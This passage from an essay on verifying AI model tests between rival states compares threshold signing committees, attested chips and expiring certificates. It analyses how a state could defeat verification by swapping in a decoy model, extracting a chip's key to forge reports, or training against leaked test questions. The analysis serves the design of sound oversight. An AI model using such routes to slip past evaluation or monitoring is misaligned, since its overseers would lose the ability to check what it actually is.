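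A committee can spread out this risk by sharing the key. In the threshold schemes that Escudero, Kondi and colleagues study, any *t* + 1 members of a committee can sign together without revealing the key. Committees usually have many more members than that, so that they can lose some shares and still sign. The threshold also affects how easily A can obtain a false certificate. Suppose A can corrupt each signer with a probability of 10%, and each honest signer is unavailable 10% of the time, all independently:

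| Signatures required | A corrupts enough signers | Absences block an honest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

In a dispute between rivals, the signers on a three-out-of-five committee aren't independent. If A and B each appoint two members and agree on a fifth, A's two will probably sign whatever A wants, and B's two will probably refuse. The fifth member then decides alone, as a neutral body would. If the rule is four out of five, each side needs one of the other's members, so each has a veto again. A committee helps most when many states belong to the agreement and most of the signers come from states with no stake in the test.

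A threshold also doesn't keep the weights secret. If all five members must read the weights and each independently has a 5% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is 23%, compared with 5% for a single reader. The members could all rely on one inspector's report instead, but then A would only have to deceive that inspector.

### A chip as the certifier

A protected chip can certify a model through attestation, a signed report of the code and data the chip has loaded. The maker puts a private key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. B sends a fresh random number, and the chip hashes the weights in its memory and signs the hash together with B's number, so A can't replay an old report. The chip works at full speed and, unlike a person, can't be bribed.

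The chip has to read everything it certifies. In VIGOR-DFA, the design in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, the modules read all of A's and B's inputs. Both states must trust the chip's maker, and each may suspect that the other's intelligence services have influenced it. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of chip-based checks. They list scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design as an open research problem.

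Physical attacks are a greater danger here than in ordinary data centres, because the suspected cheat owns the chips. A can take a chip to a laboratory and spend months trying to extract its key. With that key, A could use an ordinary computer to forge a report about any model. If B accepted reports from any of A's 100,000 chips, A would need to break only one. B could instead accept reports only from chips in a room that both states guard, and Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can secure physically. But such a room needs inspectors from both states, so the chip would not remove the need for a joint team.

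Attestation also covers only what a chip has loaded, so A can load the decoy just before the test and get a genuine report about it. The report is evidence about A's real model only if the chip was already doing A's everyday work and B chose when the report was made.

### Old certificates

A certificate can be genuine but out of date. Suppose K certified the 22% model two years ago, when it was A's best, and A has since trained the 61% model. The old signature is still mathematically valid. K can prevent A from using it by signing an expiry date along with the commitment, or by signing the latest entry in the chain of commitments that records each change to the model. B can also ask K for its list of cancelled certificates.

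A long validity period also makes a false certificate more valuable. With *G* again the value of a false pass and *P* the harm from exposure if the attempt fails, trying for a certificate that is good for *k* tests pays off on average when

α*kG* > (1 − α)*P*.

With α at 10%, *P* has to be only a ninth of *G* to deter A if the certificate covers one test, but a third larger than *G* if it covers 12. B would therefore want frequent inspections, but each one disrupts A's work and gives B's inspectors another look inside A's data centres.

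### Why not let the certifier run the test?

If A and B trust K to inspect the model, they could also give K the questions and let it run the test, which would take about a minute instead of hours. This is a serious objection to any certifier that can read the weights, because secure computation no longer protects the weights from K, and a corrupt K can mislead B as easily by certifying a decoy as by reporting a false score.

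K may never need to see the test questions. If 12 states each test A's model with their own secret questions, and K runs all the tests, K would collect all 12 sets. One leak from K could then let A train against all of them. If K only certifies the model, it holds no questions and can do its work once, before the other states have written their questions.

K may not need to see the weights either. With the sealed reader, both states trust the inspectors to tell the truth about which file they copied, but they don't have to trust them with any secrets. The difference shows in what a corrupt K could do:

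| K's role | K working for A | K working for B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the test | Reports a false score and leaks the questions | Leaks the weights |
| Reads and certifies the model | Certifies a decoy | Leaks the weights |
| Certifies identity with a sealed reader | Certifies a decoy | Refuses an honest model |

A certificate of identity is also easier to supervise than a score. Inspectors from both states can watch the reader process the file and compare the digest it displays with one that A calculated. To supervise K's calculation of a score, A's inspectors would have to see the questions or B's would have to see the weights.

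The objection is strongest when K is a chip. If both states fully trusted a chip to keep secrets and report honestly, they could load the weights and the questions into it and get the score in about a minute, with no need for secure computation. But few rivals would trust a chip that far when one of them owns it. If A broke into a chip that ran the test, A would get all of B's questions and could also falsify the score. If A broke into a chip that only certified the model, A could enter a decoy, but B's questions would stay secret, and B could reuse them once it found a better certifier.
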